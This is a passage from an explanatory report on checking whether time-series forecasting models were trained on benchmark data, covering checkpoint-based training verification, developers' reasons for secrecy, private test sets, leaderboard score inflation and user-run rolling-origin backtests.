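1. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of the data would change both, so a developer cannot easily invent a false dataset that fits a finished model.
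2. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training.
3. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights and the order.
4. The verifier measures the loss on a 1% sample of the data from each interval. A model should do unusually well on data it has just learned from, and this advantage should fade at later checkpoints.
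5. The verifier looks for unusual jumps in the weights and repeats the training for suspicious intervals to see whether the results agree.

The checks on order and memorisation add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, and repeating intervals takes additional compute. In tests on language models, the protocol detected invented checkpoints, records spliced together from two training runs, and claims to have used more data than the developer had.

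Secret additions are harder to catch because the verifier cannot measure the loss on unknown data. Choi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model over 18 intervals and added undeclared data to one of them. Repeating that interval exposed a 5% addition when the extra data were computer code, which differed from the declared data, and a 50% addition when they were of the same kind. They acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest addition confined to a few intervals.

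A benchmark is an addition of this kind. GIFT-Eval's evaluation data amount to about 0.08% of its pretraining corpus. If a developer put all of them into one of 18 equal intervals, they would make up about 1.4% of that interval, well below the smallest addition in the experiment. A full cryptographic proof of training would close this gap, but in 2023 Choi and colleagues judged the available methods too slow to be practical.

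Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and it is unclear how well the fourth step would work on time series. Yang and colleagues found no clear trace of single exposures in their small samples, but a verifier could average over thousands of windows. Choi and colleagues rule out repeating a whole training run because it would cost too much for large language models, but many forecasting models are small, and it might be affordable for a 20-million-parameter Chronos. Differences between computers prevent the final weights from matching exactly, so the verifier would have to compare the two runs interval by interval.

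The check is easier to arrange if the developer claims to have used only public data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar inspection of checkpoints for developers who say they trained only on data from a public trust. A leaderboard could do the same for models said to be trained only on GIFT-Eval Pretrain. The developer would still have to show the checkpoints and settings, but would have no private data to protect.

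### Reasons for secrecy

Privacy is one of several reasons developers have to refuse such inspections. Customer records and telemetry can reveal private information, so it is reasonable not to publish the series. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold the result of a search for benchmark data, because a match reveals only that the corpus contains something already public.

A licence can forbid a developer from naming a data supplier. Wan and colleagues generally give credit to companies that explain such a restriction clearly. Developers may also worry about competitors, since the choice and proportions of datasets can affect a model's accuracy. The European Commission accepted this concern and does not require providers to publish the exact mixture. Publishing an overlap figure would not reveal that mixture.

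Legal risk is a harder objection to answer. Wan and colleagues think copyright suits discourage companies from disclosing training data, and they mention one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. That case concerned books, and sensor readings are less likely to lead to a copyright claim. But if a developer used a dataset in breach of its licence, reporting the overlap honestly could provide evidence against the developer.

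These pressures do not fully explain why companies withhold this information. On the index, IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. One company declined to take part because it considered such transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

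Developers could also answer individual questions about what their corpus contains. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they collected training content from a particular website. A forecasting company could do the same for test series, with a public form that accepts a series and returns any match. Nixtla has already answered such questions privately for TimeGPT users, and a form would give everyone the same information.

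### Secret test data

An evaluator can avoid these negotiations by keeping the test data secret. If a hospital's admission figures have never left its computers, no developer can have trained on them. Indirect leakage is still possible, because a corpus may include other hospitals' admissions from the same flu season. A private selection from a public archive offers less protection, since the developer may have downloaded the whole archive.

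Zhang and colleagues point out that other people then depend on one organisation's judgement of its own test set, unless a trusted third party can examine it. They also warn that developers may store the inputs to a hosted model and use them to train later models. This is a particular problem in forecasting, because later requests can contain the answers to earlier ones. A user who asks for a March forecast at the end of February and an April forecast a month later has to include the March values in the second request. Running downloaded weights on the user's own computer avoids this problem.

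A private test set also becomes less reliable if developers can submit many versions of a model and see each score. If all the versions are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of ten will look about 1.5% better than it is, on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5% better. This inflation is as large as the gap between first and second place on GIFT-Eval, even though no version trained on the test data. An evaluator can limit submissions, withhold scores until a deadline or replace the data regularly.

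In August 2026, Hyndman advised users to evaluate models themselves with a rolling-origin backtest. The user picks a past date, gives the model only the data up to then and compares its forecast with what happened. The user then repeats the test for many later dates and averages the errors.

Indirect leakage can also affect tests on a user's own history. A retailer who backtests over 2020 may be testing a model that has learned from other shops' sales during the same lockdowns. Starting the backtest after the model's release is safer but leaves less data. For TimesFM 3.0, a retailer with weekly sales data would have had 13 weeks by the end of November 2026, enough for ten overlapping four-week forecasts.

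The comparison also needs a strong baseline. Hyndman cites a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, which found that papers on foundation models often implement statistical methods badly, omit them or choose them selectively. Hyndman would compare a foundation model with well-tuned exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of these, and would count running costs and delays as well as errors. Such a test can show a user which method to use on that data, even if the developer never reveals what the model was trained on.
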